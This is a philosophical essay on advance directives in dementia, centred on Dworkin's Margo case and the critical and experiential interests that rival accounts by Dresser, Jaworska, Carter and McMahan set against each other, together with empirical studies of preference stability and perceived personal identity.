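Dworkin's examples are meant to show that almost everyone has such interests. One, described in a New York Review of Books review of *Life's Dominion*, is a person in great pain who wants to go on living because she believes in not giving up. If the quality of her experience were all that mattered, staying alive could hardly be in her interest. It also wouldn't matter to anyone whether doctors kept them alive in a persistent vegetative state, but most people do care about that.

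These examples also help explain why Dworkin thinks critical interests survive when a person can no longer think about them. Hawkins quotes his discussion of a patient who has been a fighter all her life, even against hopeless odds. Some would say it is better for her to fight death to the end, even when she is unconscious and has no opinion about anything. If they are right, her interest in fighting has outlasted her ability to think about it.

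Margo, likewise, has no current view about what would make her life a success. She has lost what Dworkin calls the sense of "a past joined to a future" that a person could evaluate as a whole. But her last years still affect what kind of life she has had. Dworkin compares the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which can change the character of everything before it. On his view, Margo's life can still end badly for her even though she no longer grasps it as a whole.

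The comparison with unconscious patients only partly supports Dworkin's argument. An unconscious woman gets no pleasure from staying alive, so nothing in her present experience counts against following her old convictions. Hawkins observes that a patient like Margo would notice that she was ill and untreated, and might well be frightened. Even if Margo's critical interests survive, Dworkin still has to show that they outweigh the interests she has in her daily life.

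### The good of a whole life

He does this by ranking critical interests above experiential ones. With the ranking in place, the welfare argument has five steps.

1. What is best for a person depends on both kinds of interest, but critical interests matter more.
2. Margo's critical interests concern her whole life and survive her ability to think about them.
3. Her last competent judgement is the best guide to what they are, and she judged that years of dementia would make her life worse.
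4. Treatment would serve her experiential interests but set back her critical interests.
5. So it is best for Margo, all things considered, that the illness should kill her.

The third step holds only if Margo's judgement was reasonably well informed, a condition that Hawkins supplies and Dworkin leaves unstated. If she signed because she believed that everyone with Alzheimer's disease is miserable, she was mistaken about the facts, as in the toothpaste example, and the directive is poor evidence of what she valued. For the argument to work, she must have known that she might be happy and have objected to such a life anyway.

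Dworkin's argument can also favour prolonging life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a directive from a self-described fighter who wants life-sustaining treatment to continue whatever happens to her. Suppose she now has dementia, hates her feeding tube and keeps trying to pull it out. If critical interests outweigh experiential ones, it may be best for her to keep the tube. The example tests whether people who find the argument attractive when it spares a proud woman years of dependence would also accept it when it prolongs treatment that a patient resists.

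This argument also differs from the argument about autonomy because it doesn't require a directive. A woman's family may know that she valued independence above everything, even if she never wrote it down. Dworkin's welfare argument could therefore apply to many real patients to whom precedent autonomy doesn't. Without a directive, though, relatives and doctors have to judge what would have made her life a good one, and they may decide that the ending they would prefer for themselves is the one that fits her character.

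The ranking is the weakest part of the argument. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books agrees that critical interests matter but doubts that a person's best interests are the same as what would make her life best as a whole. A few people, such as Nietzsche, may care above all about realising an ideal in their lives. The reviewer suggests that for most of us, kindness has more to do with comfort and reassurance. This seems right about how we usually look after people. A man visiting his sick sister brings her something she likes to eat, without first considering whether it suits the theme of her life. Dworkin can answer that the stakes are higher when the question is whether Margo lives or dies. That is a reason to give her critical interests more attention, but it doesn't show that they should prevail when she is happy and wants to go on living.

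### Where Dworkin hesitates

Dworkin concludes that Margo's autonomy and her best interests both favour following the directive. If he is right, saving her would be unkind as well as disrespectful, so the case isn't the conflict most people see between respecting the earlier Margo and being kind to the later one. He describes imposing on her an ending that she had expressly tried to avoid as "an unacceptable form of moral paternalism" (quoted in Milford).

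Dworkin is much less certain that Margo's carers should let her die. In *Life's Dominion* he calls that conclusion "very troubling" and, according to the reviewer, draws back from it. In the 1986 article, he writes of the patient who pleads for treatment, "We may be unable to deny him." He says we may think it inhumane to refuse anyone who begs to live, or have other good reasons to give the treatment, but he insists that acting on these reasons violates the patient's autonomy. Carter takes Dworkin's view to be that Margo's directive ought always to be upheld. Dworkin does think the two principles require this, but he does not go so far as to say that her carers must always follow the directive.

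Dworkin's hesitation is hard to reconcile with his arguments. The obvious reason to save Margo is that she is enjoying her life, but he has already argued that her critical interests outweigh her enjoyment. The reviewer quotes Dworkin raising the possibility that critical interests may become less important in dementia and experiential interests more important. If so, the first step of the welfare argument fails for the patients it is about. Only the argument from autonomy would remain, and Margo's carers would again have to choose between respecting her decision and doing what is best for her.

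Dworkin also believes that human life has a value of its own, apart from anyone's rights or interests. He thinks people can reasonably disagree about what respecting this value requires, so it need not favour giving Margo the antibiotics. Someone who finds the value chiefly in what a person has made of her life may think that following Margo's directive respects it more than treating her would.

The difficulty is greater in the more drastic version of the directive, in which Margo asks to be killed. There is a familiar moral difference between withholding a drug and giving a lethal injection, and a doctor may refuse to do the second whatever a patient has signed. But if the welfare argument is sound, death would be good for her, and a quick, painless death would presumably be better than a slow one from pneumonia. Few people could give that injection to a cheerful woman at her easel and believe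 they were being kind. This reluctance might be squeamishness, but it might also be evidence that Dworkin gives too little weight to the life she is now enjoying.

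## Margo's present life: arguments for the later self

Dworkin was reluctant to conclude that Margo's carers should let her die, and his critics think he should have trusted that reluctance over his arguments. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser had set out a rival view in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986), seven years before *Life's Dominion* appeared. When American courts at the time decided whether an incompetent patient should be treated, they asked what the patient had wanted while competent. Dresser thought they should ask what would be good for the patient now.

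She argues that when competent people say in what condition they would rather die, they judge by the abilities and activities that make their lives worth living at the time. Illness often changes what people care about. A competent patient can take that change into account in her next decision, but a patient who has lost capacity can't, so her old instructions may no longer serve her interests. The patient also gains nothing when her doctors obey them, since she can no longer value having made the choice, and she may suffer as a result.

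Dresser's "present best interests" standard is based on how the patient experiences her life, so her interests depend on what she can still do and feel. A barely conscious patient has an interest in comfort and in avoiding pain, and one who responds to people and things also has an interest in doing what she enjoys. Dresser calls it nonsense to say that privacy or dignity affects the well-being of patients who can't grasp either. Under this standard, Margo would get her antibiotics. The standard can also support stopping treatment, as when a patient who once asked for everything possible now finds the treatment a misery.

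Dresser's example of Earle Spring shows how badly the search for past wishes can go. Spring, a 78-year-old nursing-home patient in Massachusetts, was senile but fully conscious. He needed dialysis and might have lived another five years with it, but he sometimes fought the procedure, and staff had to sedate him heavily. In 1980 the state's highest court allowed the dialysis to end because his wife and son said he would have wanted that, although it cited no clear evidence of his earlier views. According to press reports, he had told his nurses that he wanted to live. Dworkin could also criticise this decision, because Spring had left no directive.

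He can also deny that honouring past interests does nothing for a present patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his reply with the example of a sailor who wants his beautiful wooden boat preserved. The sailor wants the boat to survive, rather than to feel pleased about it, so it makes sense to look after it for his sake even when he is dead. By contrast, a woman who loved playing with dolls as a child has no interest in playing with them now if she would no longer enjoy it. Margo's wish to avoid years of dementia may be more like the sailor's. If so, Dresser is wrong that Margo can gain nothing when her carers follow it. But following the directive would end Margo's life, whereas preserving the boat does the dead sailor no harm.

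### Planning a life and imagining dementia

Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies to *Life's Dominion* that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy her life and take part in it. She denies that most people think about their lives the way Dworkin supposes. As Carter reports the objection, many of us take life one day at a time, and it is often hard to separate our serious projects from the things we merely enjoy. For example, a man who has kept an allotment for thirty years may never have asked whether it is part of a successful life or just a pleasant pastime.

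Dworkin's argument from autonomy doesn't require everyone to be a planner. It applies only to people who sign a directive like Margo's, and someone who has never thought about the shape of her life is unlikely to sign one. The objection is a bigger problem for his argument about welfare, which was supposed to cover patients without directives too. If the man with the allotment develops dementia, his children may find a theme in his life that he never saw, and then conclude that a long decline would spoil it.

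Carter goes further and doubts that a consistent life story is worth protecting. At eighteen she sang in a band and was certain her life would be incomplete without a career in music. She later gave up that ambition, partly because she realized the music was bad. Her younger self would probably have been appalled, but she doesn't think she lost anything by changing. A white supremacist who gives up his beliefs when he sees the evidence against them loses nothing of value either. Dworkin could say that a life may change direction and still make sense as a whole. Carter replies that by such a loose standard, Margo's dementia is one more change of direction, and her directive no longer has a consistent story to protect.

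This reply doesn't account for how the changes came about. Carter thought about her music and judged it poor, but Margo did not reconsider her fear of dementia and decide it was mistaken. A defender of Dworkin can argue that the value lies in people directing their own lives, however often they change course, and that Margo has stopped directing hers.

Dresser's other objection is that Margo, before she fell ill, could not know what dementia would feel like for her or what treatments would exist by then. Hawkins describes a case that removes much of this difficulty. Her imaginary patient, Rupina, signs a directive like Margo's after learning a good deal about Alzheimer's disease. She knows that it progresses slowly, that refusing treatment could therefore shorten her life by years, and that some patients seem quite happy. She simply dislikes the thought of ending her life in a demented phase.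 She then becomes one of the happy patients and tells her carers that she is afraid of dying.

Dworkin can say of Rupina, as he does of Margo, that she wasn't trying to predict what she would enjoy. Dresser might answer that knowing some patients are content is different from knowing what that contentment is like, which nobody can learn from a leaflet. This is true, but it applies to many decisions we respect. A woman who decides never to have children doesn't know what it would be like to love hers. She can find out only by having them, and we don't usually think this gives anyone else a reason to overrule her. One important difference is that if she becomes a mother after all, she can act on what she has learned, while Rupina has to rely on her carers to take notice of it.

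Hawkins accepts that Rupina's directive may be an exercise of autonomy that others ought to respect, but denies that it makes death good for Rupina. People sometimes get what they chose after careful thought and find themselves no better off by their own standards. So a competent woman's choice does not by itself make what she chose good for her, and Hawkins argues that desires Rupina no longer holds have no bearing on her welfare at all. If Hawkins is right, Rupina's carers face the conflict between respect and kindness that Dworkin thought he had removed.

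Hawkins also warns that patients like Rupina and Margo are not typical, since many people with Alzheimer's disease are often afraid or anxious. For those people, the directive and the patient's present welfare may well favor the same decision.

### Valuing without a plan

Jaworska accepts more of Dworkin's framework than Dresser does. She agrees that critical interests are special, but denies that patients with dementia must lose the ability to form them. Dworkin thinks a person needs a view of her life as a whole to have an opinion about her critical interests, while Jaworska thinks it is enough that the person still values something.

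To value something, on her account, is more than to want it. Carter lists three differences.

1. A person who values something thinks she is right to do so, whereas a craving for chocolate is neither right nor wrong.
2. Her values affect her sense of her own worth. She may be ashamed of failing her sister, but hardly of missing dessert.
3. What she values matters to her apart from how it makes her feel. She wants her sister to be well, and a pill that gave her the comforting illusion of this would not satisfy her.

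None of these requires a person to remember her past or plan her future. Jaworska describes a patient with Alzheimer's disease, from the psychologist Steven Sabat's research, who had volunteered for medical studies. The patient explained that it was possible to refuse, but that helping oneself and other people was worth doing. This reason goes beyond the pleasure of the visit, and someone who can give it may still be unable to name the month.

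Jaworska draws on this to answer both of Dworkin's arguments. If such patients still have values, they have present critical interests, so their welfare depends on more than pleasant experiences. They also keep what matters most for autonomy. Jaworska's encyclopedia entry explains that Dworkin conflates the ability to hold convictions with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. A woman with poor short-term memory may care deeply about her family but have no idea how to arrange a visit. Jaworska would have a carer arrange it for her. In the same way, if her attachment to her family gives her a reason to go on living, her doctors should act on that and set aside an older directive based on her love of independence.

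It is less clear that this helps Margo. She enjoys her painting, but the published descriptions don't show whether she thinks it is worth doing or would feel she had let herself down by stopping. In later work, Jaworska lowers the requirement from valuing to caring (Franklin-Hall 2024, *Remaining True to Ourselves*). A person cares about something if her feelings about it are strong, lasting and connected, so that she is glad when it goes well and worried when it is in danger, even if she has no opinion about whether it is good. Margo is more likely to pass this test, though someone would have to check by watching how she reacts when, for example, she runs out of paint.

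Carter suggests that Dworkin, who ties autonomy to a person's genuine convictions, could reply that what a patient values in advanced dementia is not genuinely hers. If a powerful hallucinogen made a woman announce a new set of values, nobody would hold her to them the next day. But dementia doesn't wear off as the drug does, so Dworkin needs some other reason to discount the values a patient has now.

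### Values that nobody has revised

Franklin-Hall argues that we normally ignore a person's former values because she has revised them, much as we treat the latest edition of a textbook as the author's view. But if she loses a value because she can no longer understand it, he argues, she hasn't revised it. He quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who says of such a patient that "the disease changed her mind".

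The test is whether the person is answerable for the change, meaning it would make sense to ask her why she no longer holds the value. She doesn't need to have rejected it deliberately. A man who was busy with other things and let his ideals fade is still answerable if he could have thought about them. So the middle-aged Russian is answerable for his lost socialism, and his present values are what count towards his good. Ruth is plainly answerable too. But a woman who can no longer follow the thought that a long period of dependence might mar her life is not answerable for ceasing to mind being dependent.

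Jaworska describes a patient, Mr O'Connor, whose values changed in the opposite direction from Margo's. He had been deeply religious and thought it unacceptable to withhold life-saving treatment for any reason. Alzheimer's disease weakened his ability to reason, and most of his religious beliefs gradually faded. Grieving for his wife, he now says he is ready to die. Anyone who sides with Margo's later self because it is the later one should give the same weight to what Mr O'Connor says now. A reader who hesitates in his case but not in hers may favour whichever self wants to live. If Mr O'Connor can no longer understand his old convictions, Franklin-Hall would give them some weight but would not let them settle the matter.

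Dworkin and Jaworska both ask which self has authority. Franklin-Hall thinks their approaches let one perspective at a time determine the whole of a person's good, with odd results. Suppose Ms Bell always wanted to keep certain heirlooms in the family. At eighty-five, with dementia, she happily gives them to neighbours. She still cares about making people happy, so on Jaworska's view the old wish no longer bears on her good. By eighty-eight she no longer cares about anything in Jaworska's sense, so on that view carers should return to her earlier values. Keeping the heirlooms in the family would then be good for her again, but the neighbours would already have them. Franklin-Hall thinks it more plausible that the old wish mattered throughout, alongside her pleasure in giving.

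To weigh old values against new ones, he asks us to imagine the person as she was just before her illness. She observes her later self, sympathises with what that self now cares about, and learns that she is about to be in that self's place. We then ask what she would want. An earlier Margo who had expected only misery might well tear up the directive. Rupina might repeat hers, but she might not, because she would be asking the doctors to leave her untreated while she was frightened of dying.

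Franklin-Hall discusses what is good for a person in everyday care, such as whether to keep a man properly dressed when he no longer minds being half naked. He says his conclusions won't settle disputes about life and death. They do explain why an earlier value can still count after a patient has found new ones, which Jaworska's account does not. But a value the patient never revised may still matter less than the life the patient now enjoys.

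### A present will and the ranking of interests

A person might deserve a say even if she values nothing in Jaworska's sense. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that much of the point of autonomy is to let people control their experiences by their own choices. A woman with dementia does this when she chooses a blue cup over a red one, even if she has no principle behind the choice. *Advance decisions in dementia* makes a related case for giving such patients some right to present autonomy because of the "sense of liberty" it provides.

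Dworkin can agree that carers should hand over the blue cup. He would add that choices that express a person's convictions matter far more than choices that express a passing preference, so an earlier conviction should prevail if the two conflict. That conclusion seems doubtful when the present choice concerns the patient's own body. Most people would hesitate to force a spoon into the mouth of a woman who keeps turning her head away, even if she had once signed a document asking them to.

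But a present will does not always favour life. Spring fought his dialysis and, if the reports were true, also said that he wanted to live. A carer who followed his will at each moment would have stopped the treatment when he fought it and insisted on it when he said he wanted to live. Margo, by contrast, may have expressed no will about antibiotics at all. Shiffrin's argument gives her carers a strong reason to let her paint, but it gives them a reason to save her life only if they can treat her pleasure in painting as something like a choice to go on living.

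Shiffrin also rejects the premise that critical interests always outweigh experiential ones, and so does Franklin-Hall, who points out that the smallest gain in a critical interest can't matter more than avoiding intense and prolonged pain. Suppose a man was always proud of being clean-shaven, and now, with dementia, screams whenever anyone brings a razor near him. Few people would think it good for him to have two nurses hold him down and shave him every morning.

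The ranking is more believable when the person making the sacrifice understands what it is for. A climber who endures frostbite still wants to reach the summit, but the man with the beard has forgotten why he ever shaved and feels only the fear. His old standard may still count for something, but he can no longer weigh it against the fear and decide that the shave is worth it. Margo, too, would lose her life for a purpose that no longer means anything to her.

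Dworkin could give up the claim that critical interests always win and say only that the most important ones usually do, since Margo's wish about how her life should end matters more than a shave. Jaworska replies in the encyclopedia that keeping a life story intact is a serious interest, but that a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well. She argues that a present interest in survival is more vital, and that it belongs to someone who can still care about what happens to her. She makes this argument even for patients who have lost the capacities that make someone a person, so it should apply at least as strongly to Margo.

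Whether the argument for the later self succeeds depends partly on how much Margo would lose by dying. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who takes the other side, doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in continuing to live. Margo probably has few hopes for next year to lose. She would still lose many mornings at the easel, and lacking larger plans doesn't make those mornings worth less to her.

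### Respecting authentic preferences

Carter proposes that those who decide for a patient should look for the patient's authentic preferences and follow them, whether old or new, instead of asking whether autonomy or welfare should prevail. She thinks that both of Dworkin's arguments are really about which decision reflects Margo's authentic self, and that this is the right question, though he answers it wrongly.

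Carter adapts her account of authenticity from the philosopher John Christman. A preference is authentic if the person would not feel deeply alienated from it on reflection in a variety of circumstances. It doesn't have to fit into a life story. Christman allows the reflection to be hypothetical, and Carter infers that someone else can do it for a patient who no longer can, by studying what the patient says, how she behaves and what she consistently enjoys.

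Margo's carers should imagine her as she is now, with dementia, but able to think about both her present life and her directive. She has been content every time Firlik has seen her. Carter concludes that she would be unlikely to disown that contentment and much more likely to feel alienated from the directive. So her doctors should treat the pneumonia.

The proposal usefully separates the reasons behind an instruction. Suppose Margo had also refused resuscitation, partly because she didn't want to live with dementia and partly because she wanted to die peacefully if she became frail. Resuscitation can break ribs and often fails. Nothing suggests that she has come to like pain or danger, so Carter would honour the refusal even though her objection to living with dementia has lapsed. Similarly, if a patient had refused a treatment because it was likely to make her incontinent, carers should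 assume that she still minds incontinence, unless she has had accidents and taken them calmly. Considering each reason separately is better than asking whether the whole directive is valid, and a supporter of Dworkin could adopt much of this approach.

Carter asks others to reflect on Margo's behalf. But if Margo could compare her present life with her old directive, she might come to care about how her life ends, as the earlier Margo did. Carter admits this but says it is irrelevant, because Margo will never regain the ability to reflect and shows no sign of such worries now. Yet Carter's account relies on what Margo would think if she could reflect. If the carers may imagine her with that ability, they need a reason to leave out the concerns that might come with it.

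Franklin-Hall imagines the unimpaired woman learning about her later life, which tends to favor following the directive. Carter instead imagines the later woman gaining the power to reflect, which tends to favor giving the antibiotics. To choose between these approaches, we would have to decide whether the earlier or the later Margo is the better judge, but the appeal to authenticity was supposed to settle that disagreement.

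Christman requires that people be able to reflect without "constriction, pathology, or manipulation". Carter drops the first two conditions for patients like Margo, since dementia is a permanent pathology. She might keep the third, so that settled contentment produced by secret drugging would not count as authentic. But then she needs to explain why contentment produced by disease does. One possible answer is that the drugger has wronged the patient and shouldn't benefit from it, while nobody is responsible for the disease. This is a good reason to blame the drugger, but it doesn't show which preferences are the patient's own.

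Carter agrees with Dworkin that doctors shouldn't give blood to the deranged Jehovah's Witness who asks for it, because he would disown the request once he recovered. But if he were going to remain happily deranged for life, Carter's principle seems to favour the transfusion, so anyone who thinks doctors should still withhold it has to reject the principle.

Authors still disagree about how central this conflict is to everyday decisions. In an exchange in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* about directives on food and nutrition in dementia, Shelton and Geppert (2025) reject Menzel's criticism that their earlier paper failed to address the core situations in the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser.

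### How well people predict their later wishes

Dresser's objection about knowledge is partly a claim about what people can foresee, and researchers have tested several versions of that claim. Some have asked the same people about life-sustaining treatment more than once. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) reviewed 59 studies, of which 24 gave enough data to calculate how many preferences stayed the same. In 17 of those 24, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were generally steadier among hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without serious illness, and refusals of treatment were generally steadier than requests for it.

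This is moderately good news for advance directives, most of which refuse something. But a sizeable minority of answers changed, and a doctor reading an old directive can't tell whether its author's wishes changed too. The studies are also a poor guide to Margo, because people had to understand the question to answer it a second time. The results therefore apply mostly to people who could still have rewritten their directives.

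*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis et al., 2005) compared the moods of 49 dialysis patients with those of 49 healthy people of similar age and background. For a week, handheld computers prompted the participants at intervals to record their mood. The study found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people predicted that life on dialysis would make them much unhappier.

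If people make the same mistake about dementia, some directives rest on too gloomy a forecast, and carers have reason to give those less weight. But kidney failure leaves memory and understanding largely intact, so dialysis patients can build new routines and tell others how they have adjusted. The study can't show that people with dementia adapt in the same way. Its sample was also small, and some patients may have been very unhappy even though average moods were similar.

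People may also underestimate how much they will change even if they stay well. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than those ten years younger expected. In a smaller study, participants would pay an average of 129 dollars for a concert in ten years' time by their current favourite band, but only 80 dollars for a concert that week by the band that had been their favourite ten years before.

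Most of these comparisons were between different people at one time, so they don't show that anyone's prediction was wrong. The gap could also arise because people exaggerate how much they changed in the past. The researchers checked their personality results against a survey that had followed American adults for about a decade, and concluded that faulty prediction explained at least part of the gap. They had no such check for values, which matter more here. Even if the illusion is real, it concerns ordinary changes of outlook, and we can't infer from its size whether a particular woman will stop minding the idea of dementia.

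Better data could improve directives without settling which self should have authority. Suppose a perfect study found that nearly everyone who signs a directive like Margo's would later be happy and glad of treatment. Dworkin could accept the result, because he already assumes that Margo is happy and thinks she was entitled to refuse such a life. Even if healthy people could predict exactly how dementia would feel, Dresser would still ask why an accurate forecast should allow a woman to give up a life on behalf of the later self who enjoys it.

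The findings do support asking people more precise questions while they can still answer. A directive form could describe a contented patient like Margo and ask whether the signer's refusal of treatment should apply if they became like her. Some people would realise they had only been afraid of suffering and would cross the refusal out. Rupina would leave it in, and her doctors would still have to decide what to do when she told them she was afraid to die.

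## Whether the patient with dementia is the same person

Rupina's doctors have a hard choice because the woman who signed the directive and the woman who is afraid of dying are the same person. Dworkin, Jaworska and Franklin-Hall all assume this, but some critics of advance directives reject it.

Dresser was the first to object to advance directives on this ground, according to *Descendants and Advance Directives*. The philosopher Allen Buchanan later called this objection the slavery argument, and David DeGrazia called it the someone-else problem.

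1. A directive has authority only over the person who wrote it.
2. A later patient is that person only if enough psychological connections join the two.
3. Severe dementia destroys those connections.
4. So the patient with severe dementia is not the person who wrote the directive.
5. So the directive has no authority over her treatment.

The second step is most plausible if it requires only Parfit's chain of day-to-day links, since healthy people also lose most of their direct links to the distant past. Dementia breaks the chain when a patient carries almost nothing over from one day to the next, and Margo doesn't seem to have reached that point. She forgets names, but she returns to the same picture every day and still likes painting it. A patient lively enough that we want to save her may well be too connected from day to day for the objection to apply.

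*Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* gives a more everyday reply, which is that people fear a diagnosis of dementia as something that will happen to them, not as the end of their existence. This is good evidence of how people think about the disease, but they could be mistaken, just as some people dread lying in a cold grave though they won't be there to feel it.

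### Buchanan's answer

Buchanan's *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* (1988) argues that dementia severe enough to end a patient's psychological connections with their earlier self also destroys some of the preconditions for being a person. Philosophers in this debate use "person" for a being with capacities such as self-awareness and rationality, so a living human being can fail to be one. If Buchanan is right, carers don't have to choose between one person's wishes and another's life, because the patient is not a second person.

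In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan (2002) suggests that, on a psychological view of identity, the patient stops being the same individual at roughly the point where they lose the capacities that make someone a person. A new person would appear in the same body only if brain damage erased every memory and transformed the patient's character but left self-awareness and reason intact. McMahan thinks there are very few such cases, if any.

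But the absence of a rival person doesn't give the directive any authority. If its author no longer exists, it isn't obvious why her instructions should apply to whoever is left. Buchanan and Dan Brock addressed this problem in 1990. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their view that the earlier person has "something like a property right" over what happens to a successor who is not a person, and compares this to the say people have over their own corpses. Buchanan and Brock accept that nobody could have such a right over a successor who was still a person.

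Unlike a corpse, this patient can be hungry or frightened, so a dog is a closer comparison. An owner may make many decisions about his dog, but we would think badly of him if he let a contented dog die of a curable infection because of something he had written down years earlier. A right of this kind might be enough to refuse another round of resuscitation for a patient who gets little from her life, but it seems too weak to settle whether to treat one who enjoys her days.

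### The same body

DeGrazia questions whether a human being who stops being a person ceases to exist. That follows only if we are essentially persons, and he points out that defenders of the objection have not argued for this. A student who leaves university goes on existing, and perhaps someone who loses the capacities of a person does too.

On the biological view, each of us is a human organism, and Margo is the same individual as the woman who signed the directive because she has the same heart and lungs. McMahan thinks that we are embodied minds, and that the same individual survives for as long as enough of the brain can still support consciousness. The two views disagree about whether the individual still exists when the body is in an irreversible coma, but both imply that Margo is the same individual who signed the directive. If either view is correct, the second step of the objection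 is false, and the directive is about the person who signed it.

Even if Margo is the same person who signed the directive, that alone doesn't give her carers a reason to follow it. Ruth at fifty is the same organism as Ruth at thirty, but her friends may still serve her lamb, whatever she wanted at thirty. The competent Jehovah's Witness who asks for blood is the same man who signed the document refusing it, and Dworkin would let him have the transfusion. If Margo is the same person throughout, both the directive and her present pleasure in being alive are hers. Dworkin and Jaworska agree that she is the same person, but they disagree about her case because they have different views of what gives a wish its authority.

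### How much of the future is hers to care about

McMahan uses psychological connections to assess how much reason Margo has now to care, for her own sake, about what happens to her in ten years, even if she will certainly still exist then.

McMahan imagines that you are twenty and have a disease that will kill you painlessly within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more good years, but it would erase your memory and radically change your character and values. He expects most people to doubt that they should take it. He thinks this is because the life it offers is too much like someone else's, even though you would be the one living it.

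He uses the term "time-relative interests" for what a person has reason to care about now, for her own sake. The strength of such an interest is the value that a future event will have for her when it happens, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. The number represents how strongly she is linked now to herself at that later time, including both the continuity of her brain and the psychological connections.

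McMahan assigns no figures to the example, but we can illustrate it by counting each good year as 1 and assuming that the links over the next five years are at full strength. Refusing the treatment is then worth 5, and accepting it is worth 60 times the strength of the links to the treated self. Refusal is therefore better if that strength is below one twelfth. People might also hesitate for other reasons, such as not wanting to forget their parents, so their reluctance only moderately supports the theory.

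A woman with early Alzheimer's disease has good reason to dread dementia, because it will take away a future she would have enjoyed. But on McMahan's account, she should fear pain in its last stages less than she would if her mind were going to stay intact. Parfit thought it was permissible to discount future pain in this way. McMahan thinks it is rationally required, at least where her concern is self-interested. She may still care about the later pain on moral grounds, as she would about anyone's.

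### Why McMahan sides with the earlier self

In McMahan's version, Margo has devoted her life to creative intellectual work. Early in her Alzheimer's disease, she signs a directive refusing life-saving treatment once she is no longer competent. When she later develops pneumonia, she is content, has forgotten the directive, and says when asked that she wants to live.

McMahan disagrees with Dworkin and thinks that treatment would be best for her now. In his view, a life matters as a whole because strong links unite its parts. Only weak links connect this patient to her past, so her present good depends mainly on what she is like today. Yet he concludes that her doctors should let her die. She was rational and autonomous before the dementia, for nearly all of her life. Her new wish to live is not autonomous, so it doesn't cancel her earlier wish. Her interest in surviving is also weak, because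 she has few good things ahead of her and is only loosely connected even to the future self who would enjoy them.

Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, argues that McMahan's own theory should lead him to the opposite conclusion, because if weak links reduce the importance of the life as a whole, they should also reduce the authority of the directive.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that avoiding years of dementia is worth 50 to the woman who signs, before any discount. Her links to the later patient have a strength of 0.1, so her stake shrinks to 5. Suppose also that further life would be worth 20 to the patient, whose links to herself over the coming months have a strength of 0.5, so her stake is 10. If the larger stake should prevail, the doctors should treat the patient.

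McMahan had anticipated this and replied that the discount doesn't apply to everything the earlier woman cares about. A future pain affects only the later self, but a long period of dementia also affects what kind of life the earlier years were part of. He argues that it can therefore change the meaning and value of those years after they have passed. If her interest in that meaning and value accounts for 40 of the 50 and is exempt from the discount, her stake is 40 plus a tenth of the remaining 10, or 41. She would outweigh the patient even if only about 6 of the 50 were exempt.

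Much therefore depends on whether dementia can affect the value of the earlier life in this way. McMahan describes the demented period as "dangling" outside the unified part of the life. The weaker its connection to that part, the harder it is to see how it could spoil what came before. He could answer that a poor last chapter damages a good book even if it has little to do with the rest. But a person can also have a large stake in what someone else does. If a composer's daughter burns his manuscripts, his life's work may amount to much less, and he has reason to care about that without any discount, but it doesn't follow that he may decide whether she gets antibiotics.

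McMahan therefore has to rely heavily on the claim that the rational, autonomous self ranks above the later one. That brings him close to Dworkin, whose argument also depends on the earlier self's superior abilities. Jaworska, in the encyclopedia, thinks this ranking can't justify following every earlier wish. If the woman had refused treatment only to avoid complicating her relations with relatives she didn't much care about, the patient's interest in staying alive should prevail.

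DeGrazia also thinks the earlier self has more reason to care about the years of dementia if she regards them as a true stage in the story of her life. Jaworska objects that this makes the reason partly a matter of choice. Nobody gains a self-interested reason to care about a stranger by writing him into her autobiography. The objection also applies to the young Russian, who tried to exclude his older self from his life story.

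### What relatives see

The philosophers' cases rely on judgements about when someone has become a different person, and psychologists have studied how other people make those judgements. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people close to someone with a neurodegenerative disease, most of them spouses. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest, tactless or cold. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement.

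Participants rated how much the patient was still the same person underneath, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 4.22 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, 3.37 for Alzheimer's disease and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. Severity doesn't explain the differences, since participants reported similar effects on daily life in all three groups.

The researchers then estimated how much each kind of change contributed when the others stayed the same. When moral traits such as honesty and compassion had changed by one standard deviation more, the perceived change in identity was 0.73 standard deviations greater. The figure for difficulty with language was 0.15. Neither memory loss nor changes in traits such as curiosity and humour had a measurable effect.

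This finding makes it harder to support the identity objection with the common remark that a patient "isn't the same person any more". Under the objection, every kind of psychological link counts toward identity, including memory, but the relatives' answers followed moral character much more closely. They may therefore see a kind woman who has forgotten her children's names as far closer to her former self than a man who remembers everything but has turned cruel is to his. The survey is limited because its participants were volunteers from online support groups who described the changes from memory, and because someone who already feels that their spouse is a stranger may judge the spouse's morals more harshly.

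Memory has mattered more in other studies. Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity*, describe an experiment about a man whose doctors move his brain into a new body. Participants thought he was still the same person if his memories survived the operation, but not if they were lost. Earp and colleagues also report evidence that moral improvement disturbs people's sense of someone's identity less than moral decline does. They add that most participants in this research have come from Western, educated and relatively rich societies.

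### Whether people would follow the directive

In 2020, Earp, Latham and Tobia applied this kind of research to directives, studying whether people still regard them as valid after neurodegeneration. *New Evidence on Dementia, Identity, and Decision-Making* (Toomey, 2022) describes a later experiment by Earp, Hannikainen, Dale and Latham. In it, a woman called Robin has dementia, seems happy, and develops an illness that is easy to treat but otherwise fatal. Some participants read that she had signed a directive refusing treatment, and others read only about her lifelong values. The directive affected whether participants thought doctors should treat her and whether they thought she was still her "true self", meaning who she really is deep down.

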